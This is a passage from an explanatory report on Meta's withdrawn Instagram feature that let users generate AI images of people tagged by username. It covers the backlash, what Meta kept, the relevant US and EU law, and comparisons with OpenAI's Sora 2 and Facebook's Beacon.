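Other critics objected in the same few days. Hannah Einbinder, the Emmy-winning *Hacks* actor, complained on Instagram that Meta had turned the feature on automatically, and she urged people to turn it off, Bueno Rebolledo and Dey reported. Privacy International, a London human-rights charity, told the BBC that AI companies see people's images and data as "raw material to be exploited", almost the same words Branch had used. Donald Campbell of Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology and justice, was more concerned about what users would make. Gentry, in *Meta Removes Concerning Instagram AI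 Feature After Severe Backlash*, quotes him calling the feature an "obvious recipe for disaster" after a year of harm from AI-altered images of people who had not consented. Neither organisation proposed a specific remedy in its quoted remarks.

Allegra Spender, an independent member of Australia's federal parliament, said she was "really worried" and opted out immediately, according to AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026).

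Meta at first defended the feature, telling The Guardian that the tool had strong safeguards and that people could report pictures that broke its rules. Stan writes that Zuckerberg publicly defended the safety measures less than 24 hours before the reversal. Axios attributes a very similar defence to Meta, so Stan may have wrongly attributed a company statement to Zuckerberg.

Alexandr Wang gave the first hint of a change when he told Axios that Meta was considering next steps for the product. Axios noted that Meta had not yet changed its policy. The article cites SAG-AFTRA's Thursday post, so it appeared that day or on Friday.

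Meta posted its withdrawal notice on Friday afternoon, and Lindsay published a news report 42 minutes later. SAG-AFTRA called the removal a "win", according to Quartz, and told Reuters it was "the responsible thing to do".

### Impersonation and livelihoods

For people who are not famous, the main fear was impersonation. Few companies would pay to use a student's face, but a fraudster could have tagged the student's account, made a picture of him in a hospital bed and sent it to his grandparents with a request for money. CMS listed scammers and impersonators among the concerns about the feature, but it described only potential abuse, not actual fraud.

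A false picture could also do harm without anyone losing money. Ticong warned that it might show someone at an event they never attended, and that copies could spread without that person ever seeing the original. Notifying the person pictured would help, because a student who knows about the hospital picture can warn his family. But the notice would come too late if the fraudster had already sent the picture, which is a reason to ask for consent first.

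Many ordinary users were annoyed that Meta had included them without asking. One user quoted by Gentry tried to opt out and found a switch for reels but none for posts, and hoped one for posts would appear later. Another wished their government were "keeping an eye on stuff like this".

Performers also have a financial stake because they earn money by licensing their likeness. If an actor has a contract to advertise one brand of watch, a convincing picture of her wearing a competitor's watch earns her nothing and might upset the company paying her. CAA wanted to prevent this kind of false endorsement. A single on-off switch would be a crude way to do so, because the actor might welcome pictures made by fans, refuse all advertisements, or allow some advertisements for a fee. In its published statements, CAA did not ask Meta to pay anyone, but its demand that artists be able to "set their own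 terms" could include payment.

Fstoppers' *Meta Just Made Your Public Instagram Photos Fair Game for AI* warned that anything photographers posted to attract work, including portraits of other people, had become reference material for strangers. A wedding photographer could lose her clients' trust if her portrait of the bride turned up in an AI picture, even though she had no part in making that picture.

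Fstoppers was probably wrong to tell photographers that opting out protected only future posts. Ticong reported that the switches blocked future use of an account's photos, which would include photos already posted. The test in Digital Camera World also suggests this, since Meta AI refused to make a picture of Hillary Grigonis while her reuse setting was off.

Grigonis also objected to the imitation of her style. Neither an opt-in nor the withdrawal would have addressed that, because Meta AI could imitate her style from a written description alone.

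### The size of the reaction

Nobody has published a reliable count of the people who objected. Fortune wrote of "many Instagram users", Lindsay of "days of public outcry" and Gentry of an "overwhelming backlash", but none of them gave a figure. Android Authority polled its readers on whether they would let Instagram use their posts for AI content, but the poll had only 54 votes and appeared in an article that recommended opting out.

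The only large number in some news reports is SAG-AFTRA's membership of 160,000, but it does not measure the reaction to the feature. Some members may have followed the union's advice, while others may have no Instagram account or may not have cared.

Meta has not released the number of people who opted out or the number who complained, though it could count both. PPC Land noted that Meta also did not disclose how many images people made with the feature or how many accounts they used.

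There is better evidence that the critics were varied than that they were numerous. Within days, the feature drew objections from Hollywood, privacy groups in the United States and Britain, and an Australian politician. But Instagram has about 2 billion daily users, so even a million objectors would have been 0.05% of them. The public may well have rejected the feature, but the evidence for this comes from organisations' statements and a few quoted users.

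### The withdrawal notice

In a four-sentence notice, Meta withdrew the @-mention feature it had announced, saying the feature had "missed the mark". Meta said it had intended to offer "a useful creative tool" and give people control. It also noted that it had updated the article.

In its statement, Meta named no critics, did not specify the feedback and did not use the word "consent." Meta did not say whether the removal was permanent, so it could still bring the feature back with the same default or a different one.

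CAA, SAG-AFTRA and Klosowski had all asked for an opt-in. Removing the feature met their immediate objection, because nobody could now use an account this way without permission. But Meta did not have to accept the principle that a company should obtain consent before using someone's likeness, so a later product could raise the same dispute.

### What Meta removed and what it kept

Meta removed one function and kept or expanded the rest of the product:

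| Part of the product | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| Using a public account's photos by typing its username | Removed it on 10 July |
| Muse Image in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai | Kept it |
| Image generation in WhatsApp chats with Meta AI | Kept it, in a limited number of countries |
| AI effects for Instagram Stories | Kept them, in the United States |
| Editing and combining photos that users upload | Kept it |
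| Muse Image for advertisers | Kept its plan to offer it within weeks |
| Muse Image for outside programmers | Added it by September 2026 |

Quartz confirmed that the withdrawal did not affect WhatsApp or the Meta AI app and, citing The New York Times, reported that the Instagram effects remained. Marketing-Interactive's *Meta pulls Instagram's Muse Image feature after privacy backlash* reported that Meta had made several of the effects with Instagram creators and had added an editing screen that lets users preview a change before sharing it.

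Users could still depict someone without permission by saving and uploading that person's photos. They could also still use the @ sign in requests. According to PPC Land, a separate function lets people use it to add photos they have uploaded, so an @ in a request after 10 July does not mean that the withdrawn feature had returned.

Meta had good reasons, unrelated to Instagram accounts, to keep the model. It had previously relied on outside companies, including Midjourney and Black Forest Labs, for image generation. The Washington Examiner cites a Bloomberg report that Meta committed more than $100 million to using Black Forest Labs' technology in 2025. Using its own model could reduce such costs.

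Advertising also offered a large market. Meta planned to add Muse Image to Advantage+ creative, its set of automated tools for making ads. PPC Land reports that by the end of March 2026, more than 8 million advertisers were using at least one of Meta's AI tools to make ads, twice as many as about four months earlier.

Meta did not say whether advertisers would have to opt in. Like Instagram's users, they could be enrolled by default. In late June, the outdoor retailer REI had discovered that Meta had enrolled it in a different AI tool without its knowledge. According to PPC Land, the tool altered a supplier's photograph of a bicycle, and the visibly deformed image ran on Instagram for about a week before REI's staff noticed.

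Meta later gave outside programmers access to Muse Image. The Meta Model API, which lets other companies' software send requests to Meta's models, had opened on 9 July with Muse Spark 1.1, and by September it also offered Muse Image at one cent per image. Meta advertises the service for generating, editing and composing images and does not mention fetching photos from Instagram. An outside app could presumably still make a picture of someone from photos that its user had saved.

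Pictures made through other companies' apps may be harder to trace. When Meta promised the Content Seal watermark at launch, it mentioned only its own app and website, so these pictures may not carry it.

### Pictures people had already made

Before Meta withdrew the feature, Public Citizen had complained that opting out did not remove images the feature had already generated. The withdrawal seems to have ended new requests without removing those images either. Pixsy, a company that helps photographers find copies of their work, pointed out that Meta had not said it removed them. Pixsy benefits when photographers worry about this, but it is right that Meta's withdrawal notice does not mention existing images.

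Meta could probably have deleted the pictures stored in its own apps, but not the copies users had downloaded. Users could upload those copies to Muse Image and keep editing them, so someone who made a picture of a colleague on 9 July could have put the colleague in a new scene a week later without the @-mention feature.

Meta did not say in its notice what it did with its working copies of the photos its software had retrieved. It may have discarded them at once or kept them for a time. The original posts remained on Instagram either way.

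The notice also did not include a list of the pictures or a way for the people depicted to request one. Some of them may still not know that the pictures exist.

### The coalition's letter to Zuckerberg

After the withdrawal, Public Citizen and 38 other organisations wrote to Zuckerberg. The signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union, Common Sense Media, the Consumer Federation of America and SAG-AFTRA. In their undated open letter, *Meta Must Put Consent Before AI Data Collection*, they welcomed the removal as an acknowledgement that the public expects stronger privacy protection, but said "the underlying concerns remain unresolved".

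Their largest concern was now wearable technology. Citing press reports, the coalition warned that Meta was developing devices that could continuously record users and the people around them, and that future versions might hide the signs of recording. Instagram users could at least turn off a setting, but someone walking past a stranger's camera glasses has no account with the device and so no setting to change.

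The coalition made four demands:

- Meta should obtain clear, affirmative consent before it collects or processes biometric information, which includes measurements of a face that can identify someone.
- It should cease practices that "replicate a person's voice or likeness, or train AI models".
- It should make privacy protections easy to understand and use, and turn them on by default "where appropriate".
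- It should publicly commit to consent, rather than collecting as much data as possible, as the guide for its products.

The second demand is badly worded. Read literally, it would require Meta to stop training AI models altogether and to stop making pictures even of people who had asked for them. The coalition probably meant only training and pictures without people's consent, since the rest of the letter is about permission. But Meta could easily reject the literal demand as unreasonable and avoid the narrower one. The coalition also wrote of the "market removal of Muse", although Meta had kept Muse Image.

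The letter was also broader than the July complaints because the coalition wanted a rule for products that Meta had not yet released, whereas CAA and SAG-AFTRA had mainly wanted one default changed. The coalition sent copies to congressional oversight committees and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, and asked Zuckerberg for a "timely reply". Public Citizen published the letter without an answer from Meta, which may have responded privately or not at all.

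### Later products

There is no sign that Meta had restored the @-mention feature by early December 2026. The most similar tool was "Your likeness", which Meta still offered in November. Its permission setting already existed in May, so Meta did not build the tool as an opt-in replacement in response to the criticism.

After the withdrawal, Marketing-Interactive reported that Meta was "also rolling out new controls" over the use of public content in AI creations. The controls it described match the opt-out switches that Meta had introduced with the feature in July, including the menu where users could find them, though readers could take them for a replacement.

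Muse Video has caused similar confusion. Fortune listed it among Meta's July releases, and Stan wrote that it remained available after the withdrawal, but Meta had only previewed it. Meta did not list the model on its developer site in September, and still described it as "coming soon" in its launch post in October. Companies often don't update old posts, so this does not rule out a release later in the autumn. In July, Tubefilter suggested that Meta consider an opt-in system for Muse Video if it wanted to avoid further scrutiny.

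The Muse product that Meta launched in Britain in November 2026 is a separate product, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Its launch did not bring back the Instagram feature. *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, reported that Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The regulator had told Meta before the launch that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how the product uses their personal data.

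## Which laws governed the use of people's photos

No single American law covers everything the @-mention feature could do with a photo. Suppose a man in Ohio tagged a woman in Chicago whom he had never met and asked for a picture of her gambling at a casino. Her public account included a professional photographer's portrait of her and a female cousin at a wedding. The cousin had no Instagram account. The photographer might object to the copying of the portrait and the two women to the use of their faces, and different laws govern those complaints.

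### Instagram's licence

Tutor concluded that Meta "acted within its rights" because Instagram users license the company to use their content. Under a November 2025 copy of Instagram's *Terms of Use*, anyone who posts a photo allows Meta to modify it and "create derivative works" from it without payment. The wording is much older than Muse Image. Inforrm (2018), a media-law blog, quoted it that September and complained that the terms required close to a university reading level.

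Tutor's conclusion works best for a selfie, because the woman normally owns the copyright in a photo she took herself and has licensed it to Meta. But the licence must be "consistent with your privacy and application settings", a limit that comes just after the passage Tutor quotes. Someone who had turned off reuse could therefore argue that Meta had no licence to use her photos this way. That argument would be weaker for people who had never changed their settings, since Meta's default allowed reuse.

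The wedding portrait is harder for Meta. Users promise that they own or have obtained all the necessary rights to what they post, but the woman cannot license a copyright she does not hold. The photographer may have allowed her to share the portrait online but not to authorise altered versions.

To win an infringement claim, the photographer would have to own a valid copyright and show that someone copied original parts of the portrait. In the United States, he would normally have to register the photo before suing. Meta could argue fair use, which depends on the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the original. A casino scene that kept only the woman's face would copy little of the photographer's work, because copyright protects his lighting and composition but not her features. A version that kept the whole portrait and changed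 the background would copy much more.

Changing a photo's appearance does not automatically make copying it fair use. In 2023 the US Supreme Court sided with the photographer Lynn Goldsmith over Andy Warhol's reworking of her portrait of Prince, partly because both pictures illustrated magazine stories about him. In its copyright guidance, Meta warns users that they may infringe even if they modified the work or found it on the internet.

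The licence is weakest as a defence for using people's faces. It applies to content "covered by intellectual property rights (like photos or videos)", and the cousin never agreed to it. The woman did agree, but permission to adapt her photo does not clearly include permission to depict her somewhere she has never been. A separate clause lets Meta show users' usernames and profile pictures beside advertisements, so Meta knew how to ask for permission to use someone's identity, but the terms contain no similar clause for AI pictures.

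Loeb & Loeb's *When Does an AI Alteration Become a New Depiction?* describes a related New York lawsuit over a negotiated licence. The model Francheska Pujols had licensed specified photos and videos of herself to the retailer Rainbow USA, and she alleges that Rainbow exceeded the licence by creating synthetic images of her. If she wins, it will be harder to argue that a general licence to adapt photos also covers new depictions of the people in them.

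Tutor is probably right about copyright in photos that account holders took themselves, at least where they had left reuse turned on. But her broader conclusion about Meta's rights does not follow.

Under the terms, users agree to cover Meta's losses from claims arising out of their use of Instagram, so Meta could even try to recover the cost of the photographer's lawsuit from the woman. A court might refuse to enforce that clause against someone who had not asked for the picture. Meta limits its own liability to her to the greater of $100 and what she paid it in the past year.

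### The right of publicity

Many US states give people a right of publicity, which lets them control commercial use of their name or likeness. Instagram's terms choose California law, where the main statute is Civil Code section 3344. The woman would have to show that:

1. Meta knowingly used her photograph or likeness.
2. It did so on or in products, or to advertise or sell something.
3. She had not consented beforehand.
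4. The use injured her.

If she won, she could recover $750 or her actual losses, whichever was greater, as well as Meta's profits from the use.

The second requirement is the main obstacle. The man wanted a picture for his own amusement, and nobody used it to sell anything. The woman would have to argue that Meta used her likeness in a product by using her photos as input to a commercial image generator. That argument is plausible but goes well beyond the usual case of a face on a T-shirt or in an advertisement.

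Meta could cite the reuse setting as evidence that the woman had consented. This evidence would be weak if she had never seen the setting, especially since Meta had switched it on for her.

People do not need to be famous to bring these claims. In 2011 a federal judge let ordinary Facebook users pursue a claim over advertisements that showed their names and pictures to friends, and Facebook later settled for $20 million. More recently, Kaelyn Lunglhofer, a University of Tennessee student, sued the operators of the dating app Meete, alleging that they turned a TikTok video from her high school graduation day into a sexually suggestive advertisement. Both cases involve advertising, which the casino picture does not.

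California's courts also recognise an older, unwritten version of the right. It covers use of someone's identity to the defendant's advantage, "commercially or otherwise", so the woman would not need to link the picture to a sale. Meta could argue that the picture was transformative, meaning it added enough creative expression to become more than a likeness. That defence would be stronger for a clay cartoon of her than for a realistic photo at a casino.

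Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a newer law written with AI in mind, took effect in July 2024. It lets people sue anyone who knowingly makes their voice or likeness available to the public without authorisation. They can also sue the provider of a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's likeness without authorisation. If the woman had lived in Nashville, the case might have depended on what counted as the tool. Muse Image as a whole has many other uses, so it probably falls outside the law. The @-mention feature on its own is more likely to be covered, because depicting a chosen account holder was one of its main uses.

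Meta might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. The law fits poorly here because Meta's own model made the picture, but courts have not settled how it applies to AI output.

### Face templates in Illinois

The woman may also have a claim under the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of Illinois, her home state. She would not have to show that her likeness was used commercially or that she lost money. Before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell that person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must also publish a policy on keeping and destroying such data. The law sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

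Meta did not notify people when someone tagged them. It might cite Instagram's privacy policy, which it extended to its AI products in December 2025. *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that the revised policy covers information that other people give Meta's AI about a user. A general policy would be a poor substitute for a written release, and the cousin had no reason to read it.

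The harder question is whether making a likeness involves collecting a face template, a set of numbers that software can compare with other faces to recognise someone. BIPA excludes photographs, so retrieving the portrait would not by itself fall under the law. Muse Image must have captured something distinctive about the woman's face to draw her recognisably. But if it used those numbers for only one picture and did not keep them, they might not be usable for recognising her among other people.

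Two courts have reached different results on Meta's earlier face software. Biometric Update's *Meta scores biometric privacy lawsuit win over Facebook non-users* describes a June 2024 decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States. Facebook had scanned uploaded photos and converted the faces of people without accounts into strings of numbers called face signatures. The court held that these were not biometric identifiers because an identifier must be capable of identifying someone, and the evidence did not show that Facebook could identify non-users from their signatures.

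In Illinois, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel allowed a case to continue over face filters in Messenger, Meta's chat service. Meta said it did not store biometric data or use it to identify people, but according to the law firm Nelson Mullins, the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Meta could match face scans to users' names. The woman's case looks more like this one, because the man gave Meta's software her username, which identified the account the photos came from. The cousin, who had no account, is closer to the people in the Ninth Circuit case.

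The outcome could depend on how the feature selected photos, which Meta has not explained. If the software searched the woman's account for the face that appeared most often, it probably compared faces, which is very close to face recognition. If it took her five latest posts, the claim would be weaker.

Meta probably could not avoid BIPA by relying on the California choice-of-law clause in its terms. It made this argument soon after the Messenger case reached Judge Rosenstengel's court, according to her *Memorandum and Order*. MLex's *Meta loses US summary judgment ruling in Messenger and Messenger Kids case* (2026) reports that she rejected the argument again in February 2026, finding that it would mean "the negation of a critical statutory privacy right".

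Meta had settled expensive lawsuits under these laws before it launched Muse Image. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), filed in a separate case about voice recordings, lists a $68.5 million settlement over Instagram in 2023 and a $1.4 billion settlement with Texas in 2024 under a similar state law. The settlements do not prove that Meta broke the law, but its lawyers almost certainly knew the risk of using people's faces without written consent.

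### Federal law on intimate images and digital replicas

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, would not help the woman in the casino picture. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI forgeries. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or caused it, and that the image was not a matter of public concern. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted.

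The Act covers only images of nudity or sexual conduct, and it criminalizes publishing them or threatening to, but not generating them.

The proposed NO FAKES Act would cover more, giving everyone a federal right to authorise realistic digital replicas of their voice or likeness, with exceptions for uses such as news and satire. People could sue anyone who knowingly distributed unauthorised replicas, and platforms would have to remove such replicas on request. The bill would also make companies liable for products designed primarily to produce unauthorised replicas of specific people. This would raise the same dispute as in Tennessee over whether to judge Muse Image as a whole or only the @-mention feature.

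Members of both parties reintroduced the bill in April 2025. It was not law when Meta launched the feature, and there is no sign that Congress had passed it by early December 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Whether users could tag people abroad

Meta launched the feature for users in the United States, but the photos they could use may have come from accounts in other countries. Axios reported that people could tag "any adult's public Instagram account", which taken literally includes an account in Berlin or Sydney. Meta does not appear to have said whether it excluded accounts held abroad.

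Other evidence is suggestive but weak. The Australian politician Allegra Spender opted out, and a South African site described the relevant settings. But those settings also controlled ordinary reuse on Instagram, so their availability in a country does not prove that users elsewhere could tag its residents.

Meta released different parts of the product in different countries, so a person could have had Muse Image on WhatsApp without the @-mention feature.

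If an American user could tag someone in Berlin, European data protection law could have applied even though Meta had not launched the feature in Europe. Meta serves its European users through an Irish company, and the law protects their personal data wherever Meta's software processes it.

### Consent and legitimate interests in Europe

The European Union treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. Under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs one of six legal bases to use such data. A photo of a recognisable person counts as personal data even if the photo is public. Britain kept very similar rules after leaving the EU. In the United States, a company can generally use personal data unless a specific law forbids it.

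Consent and legitimate interests were the two realistic legal bases for the @-mention feature. Consent must be a clear, informed choice, so a setting that Meta had switched on would not qualify. To rely on legitimate interests, Meta would need a lawful purpose, such as offering a creative tool, and have to show that using the photos was necessary for it. Meta's interest would then have to outweigh the rights and reasonable expectations of the person depicted, who would also have a right to object.

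The Decoder predicted that an opt-out default would probably not hold up in the EU. That is likely but not certain, because Meta has already defended an opt-out there. In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, a higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts and accepted that the company could rely on legitimate interests. But the @-mention feature used a person's photos to depict them for a stranger, which affects them much more directly than training does and would be harder to justify.

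Meta's case is also weak on necessity. It already had a similar opt-in tool, "Your likeness", so a regulator could reasonably ask why it also needed the photos of people who had not opted in.

Public accounts also contain pictures of people who never chose to appear on them. On 2 December 2026, Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, criticised two influencers for posting photos and videos of their own children without a legal basis. Its *To influencere skal fjerne indhold med deres børn* (2026) reports that they must remove the material from their public profiles. If a parent can lack a legal basis for posting a child's photo, Meta cannot assume it has one for reusing every photo on a public account.

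The GDPR has stricter rules for biometric data used to uniquely identify someone, and usually requires explicit consent. An ordinary photo counts as biometric data only when software processes it for that purpose. How Meta's software selected and encoded faces therefore matters under European law as well as Illinois law.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads EU supervision of Meta. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) deals separately with legal basis, transparency, the right to object and children's data, and the feature would have raised all four issues. In Britain, the ICO's standard for Meta's Muse agent was that the wider public should have control, as well as users. The @-mention feature would have had difficulty meeting that standard because it gave people like the cousin no control.

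CMS advised companies to give notice before launching such features and to offer genuine opt-ins. But the firm described this as a growing expectation among users and regulators, and did not identify any law that Meta had broken.

### What Article 50 requires for deepfakes

The EU's AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Article 50 sets separate duties for the company that provides a generator and for those who use it professionally:

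- The provider must mark AI-generated output in a form that software can detect.
- A professional user who makes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, clearly and no later than when someone first sees it. For obviously artistic or satirical work, a less intrusive disclosure is enough.

The Decoder questioned whether Content Seal, Meta's invisible watermark, would satisfy the labelling rules. An invisible mark can meet the provider's duty if it is reliable enough, but not the professional user's duty, because viewers would not see it. An advertising agency that used Muse Image to put a real person in a realistic scene would need a visible label or something equally clear. The man in Ohio would not need one even if he lived in the EU, because the Act exempts people using AI for purely personal purposes.

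Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, as The Decoder had expected. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, kept that date for deepfake disclosures. It gave providers of generators on the EU market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. Meta had removed the @-mention feature on 10 July, so neither duty applied to it. Both duties concern only disclosing that a picture is artificial, so Article 50 would not have required Meta to ask the woman's permission.

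### Lawsuits and regulators

No lawsuit or regulatory case specifically about the @-mention feature appears to have become public by early December 2026. The closest is a proposed class action filed in an Illinois federal court on 4 September, which is mainly about NameTag, an unreleased face-recognition system for Meta's smart glasses. Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026) names the plaintiffs as Francisco Alvarez of Illinois, Jeremy Wahl of California and a child of each.

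The case also involves Muse Image, which the plaintiffs allege Meta trained on photos from Facebook and Instagram. They allege that the trained model retains information about people's faces. They also allege, according to their lawyers, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), that Meta can extract and store biometric information when users submit photos in prompts. That claim could apply to reference images, but the lawyers' summary does not mention usernames or the withdrawn feature. The plaintiffs rely on BIPA, section 3344 and California's constitutional right to privacy.

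The News International's *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (2026) reports that Meta called the lawsuit meritless and said it misrepresented the company's practices. Meta has since asked a judge to dismiss what appears to be the same case. Two of its arguments, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*, are that the plaintiffs cannot show Meta used their particular photos and that BIPA exempts the company because it has a financial services subsidiary.

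The first argument would help Meta less in a case about the @-mention feature. One photo's role in training is very hard to trace, but a request containing a username identifies the account, and Meta may have kept records of such requests. The second argument could defeat any BIPA claim over the feature, however strong the evidence. BIPA exempts certain financial institutions and their affiliates, and the judge will have to decide whether the exemption covers a company whose main business is social media.

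The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence that the feature was legal. The woman in Chicago would probably never learn about the casino picture. If she did, Instagram's terms would generally require her to bring her claim in individual arbitration or small claims court, unless she had opted out of arbitration within 30 days of accepting the terms. She could not join a class action. Intellectual property disputes are an exception, but it is unclear whether a right-of-publicity claim would qualify. Her cousin, who never accepted the terms, could go straight to court.

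The Federal Trade Commission could act on its own under an order that took effect in 2020. The order requires Meta to obtain express consent before using face-recognition templates in ways that go materially beyond what it has told users. The commission would first have to establish that the @-mention feature used such templates, as a plaintiff would under BIPA. It has not announced an investigation of the feature.

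## How other withdrawn or narrowed features compare

May argues that Meta acted strategically, citing a pattern as well as the July episode. In Creative Bloq he describes "almost a template", in which a company ships a feature, gets shouted at, apologises and does the same with its next product. His one example from another company is OpenAI's video model Sora 2, which he says ran into "near-identical criticism over an opt-out feature" before OpenAI changed course and shut the feature down.

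Because a single example can't establish a pattern, it is fairer to compare several cases on the same points: what the company switched on by default, who could be harmed, how soon and under what pressure the company changed it, and whether the feature came back in another form.

### Sora 2's rules for characters and for people

OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with an invite-only app, Sora, for making and sharing short videos. The company had different rules for copyrighted characters and living people. Studios and other copyright owners had to opt out if they didn't want their work to appear, according to Reuters' *OpenAI launches new AI video app spun from copyrighted content* (2025). SpongeBob could therefore appear in a user's video unless the studio that owned the character had opted out.

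Living people had to opt in, using a tool then called Cameo. They recorded themselves turning their heads and reciting a random string of numbers, presumably to prevent anyone from enrolling someone else from a photograph. They then decided who could use their likeness. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), they could withdraw permission at any time, and see and delete any video that included them, even another user's draft. OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters", which makes its documents easy to misread because the dispute over opting out concerned fictional characters.

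May is right that the criticism was similar. CAA objected to Meta's feature in July 2026. The previous October, it had opted its clients out of Sora 2, complaining that the app "exposes our clients and their intellectual property to significant risk" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*). But the two companies treated living people in opposite ways. OpenAI's written policy already required their opt-in, which CAA and SAG-AFTRA would later demand from Meta.

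The policy sometimes failed. During the invite-only launch, users generated videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. Cranston alerted SAG-AFTRA, and TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that OpenAI apologised to the union. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Cranston and the agencies, SAG-AFTRA (2025) described opt-in as OpenAI's policy "from the start" and the videos as unintentional. A poorly enforced opt-in policy may hurt an actor as much as an opt-out default would, but the remedy is different because OpenAI could strengthen its filters without changing the rule.

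The closest match to Meta's default was Sora's treatment of the dead. Users could make videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Kurt Cobain without anyone's explicit consent, according to NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*. OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in mid-October, after his estate complained, and said that other estates could ask for the same, which left families to opt out. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that OpenAI had not made clear who counted as a historical figure.

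### OpenAI's retreat on characters

OpenAI retreated on copyrighted characters as quickly as Meta did on Instagram accounts, each on the Friday after a Tuesday launch. In those three days, Sora filled with clips of characters from *South Park*, *Dragon Ball Z* and *Rick and Morty*, Cartoon Brew reported, while agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out. In *Sora update #1*, published on 3 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised copyright owners controls "similar to the opt-in model for likeness". He also proposed sharing revenue with owners who allowed people to use their characters.

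Altman's wording confirms that the opt-in for real people already existed. Some press reports were unclear about this. NPR, for example, wrote that he had let rights holders opt in to the use of "their likenesses", but his post offered new controls only over characters.

The dispute continued after the promise. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, complained that infringing videos had multiplied on Sora and social media. By 20 October OpenAI was saying it would block well-known characters on its public feed and take down videos that broke the rules, according to MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025).

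*After successful Sora PR, Sam Altman switches from opt out* (2025), a post on the AI and copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, had already made an argument much like May's. It called the reversal "predictable" and accused OpenAI of orchestrating controversy to win coverage. The supposed motives differ slightly, since May argues that companies want to measure the backlash and the blog argues that OpenAI wanted publicity. Sora topped Apple's App Store chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but a new app that put people's friends into realistic videos might have done that without a copyright fight.

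OpenAI very likely expected the complaints. Reuters predicted on launch day that the policy would "ruffle feathers" in Hollywood, and Altman wrote that the company had discussed the matter at length beforehand. OpenAI had begun telling studios and agencies how to opt out in the week before the launch, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (2025), and Disney had opted out by launch day. This effort suggests that OpenAI did not plan to drop the rule by Friday.

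OpenAI may also have chosen the opt-out deliberately, to strengthen its position in licensing negotiations. Disney opted out at first, but later in 2025 it agreed to license more than 200 characters for AI video and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Such a strategy would be aimed at companies with something to license, whereas most of the people Meta included had nothing Meta needed to negotiate for.

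Kristelia García, who teaches intellectual property law at Georgetown, gave NPR a simpler explanation. State laws vary and may not cover deepfakes, so a company may see "little legal downside to just letting things ride unless and until someone complains". On this view, OpenAI didn't need to know in advance whether it would keep the policy.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

Within three days of launching the app, OpenAI promised to replace the opt-out, and it kept the app running. It announced the end of the whole product on 24 March 2026, almost six months after the launch, although May's phrase about shutting the feature down suggests that the criticism ended it.

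OpenAI gave commercial reasons for closing Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora used a great deal of computing power, which was scarce across the industry. Downloads had fallen 45% by January. The closure also ended the Disney deal, under which no money had changed hands. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes the earlier alarm over deepfakes and the outcry that forced OpenAI to restrict videos of public figures, but OpenAI cited neither as a reason for closing Sora. The app and website closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the service for outside programmers.

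Shortly before the closure, OpenAI was relaxing its rules on real people. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), dated the day before the announcement, users could turn photos of family and friends into videos after attesting that the people in them had consented. Those people no longer had to enrol, so OpenAI was relying on the uploader's word, though it filtered these videos more strictly than cameos. A company that retreats under protest may therefore loosen a related rule a few months later, when it is under less scrutiny.

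### Facebook's Beacon

Meta reversed course over an opt-out default long before Muse Image, when the company was still called Facebook. Infopackets' *Facebook's Mea Culpa* reports that the company announced Beacon on 6 November 2007 with 44 partner companies. When a logged-in Facebook user bought something on a partner's website, a pop-up window asked about sharing the purchase with friends. If the user overlooked the window, Facebook shared the purchase anyway. This happened to Sean Lane, who had bought a ring to surprise his wife. She found out through Facebook.

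MoveOn.org, an American progressive campaign group, opposed Beacon early and demanded a way to turn it off, according to Salon's *Facebook finally lets users turn off privacy-invading ads* (2007). *Apologetic, Facebook Changes Ad Program* (Story, 2007) also lists advertisers among the critics. They had leverage that ordinary users lacked because Beacon was an advertising product. Facebook made Beacon opt-in about three weeks after the launch and added a complete off switch on 5 December.

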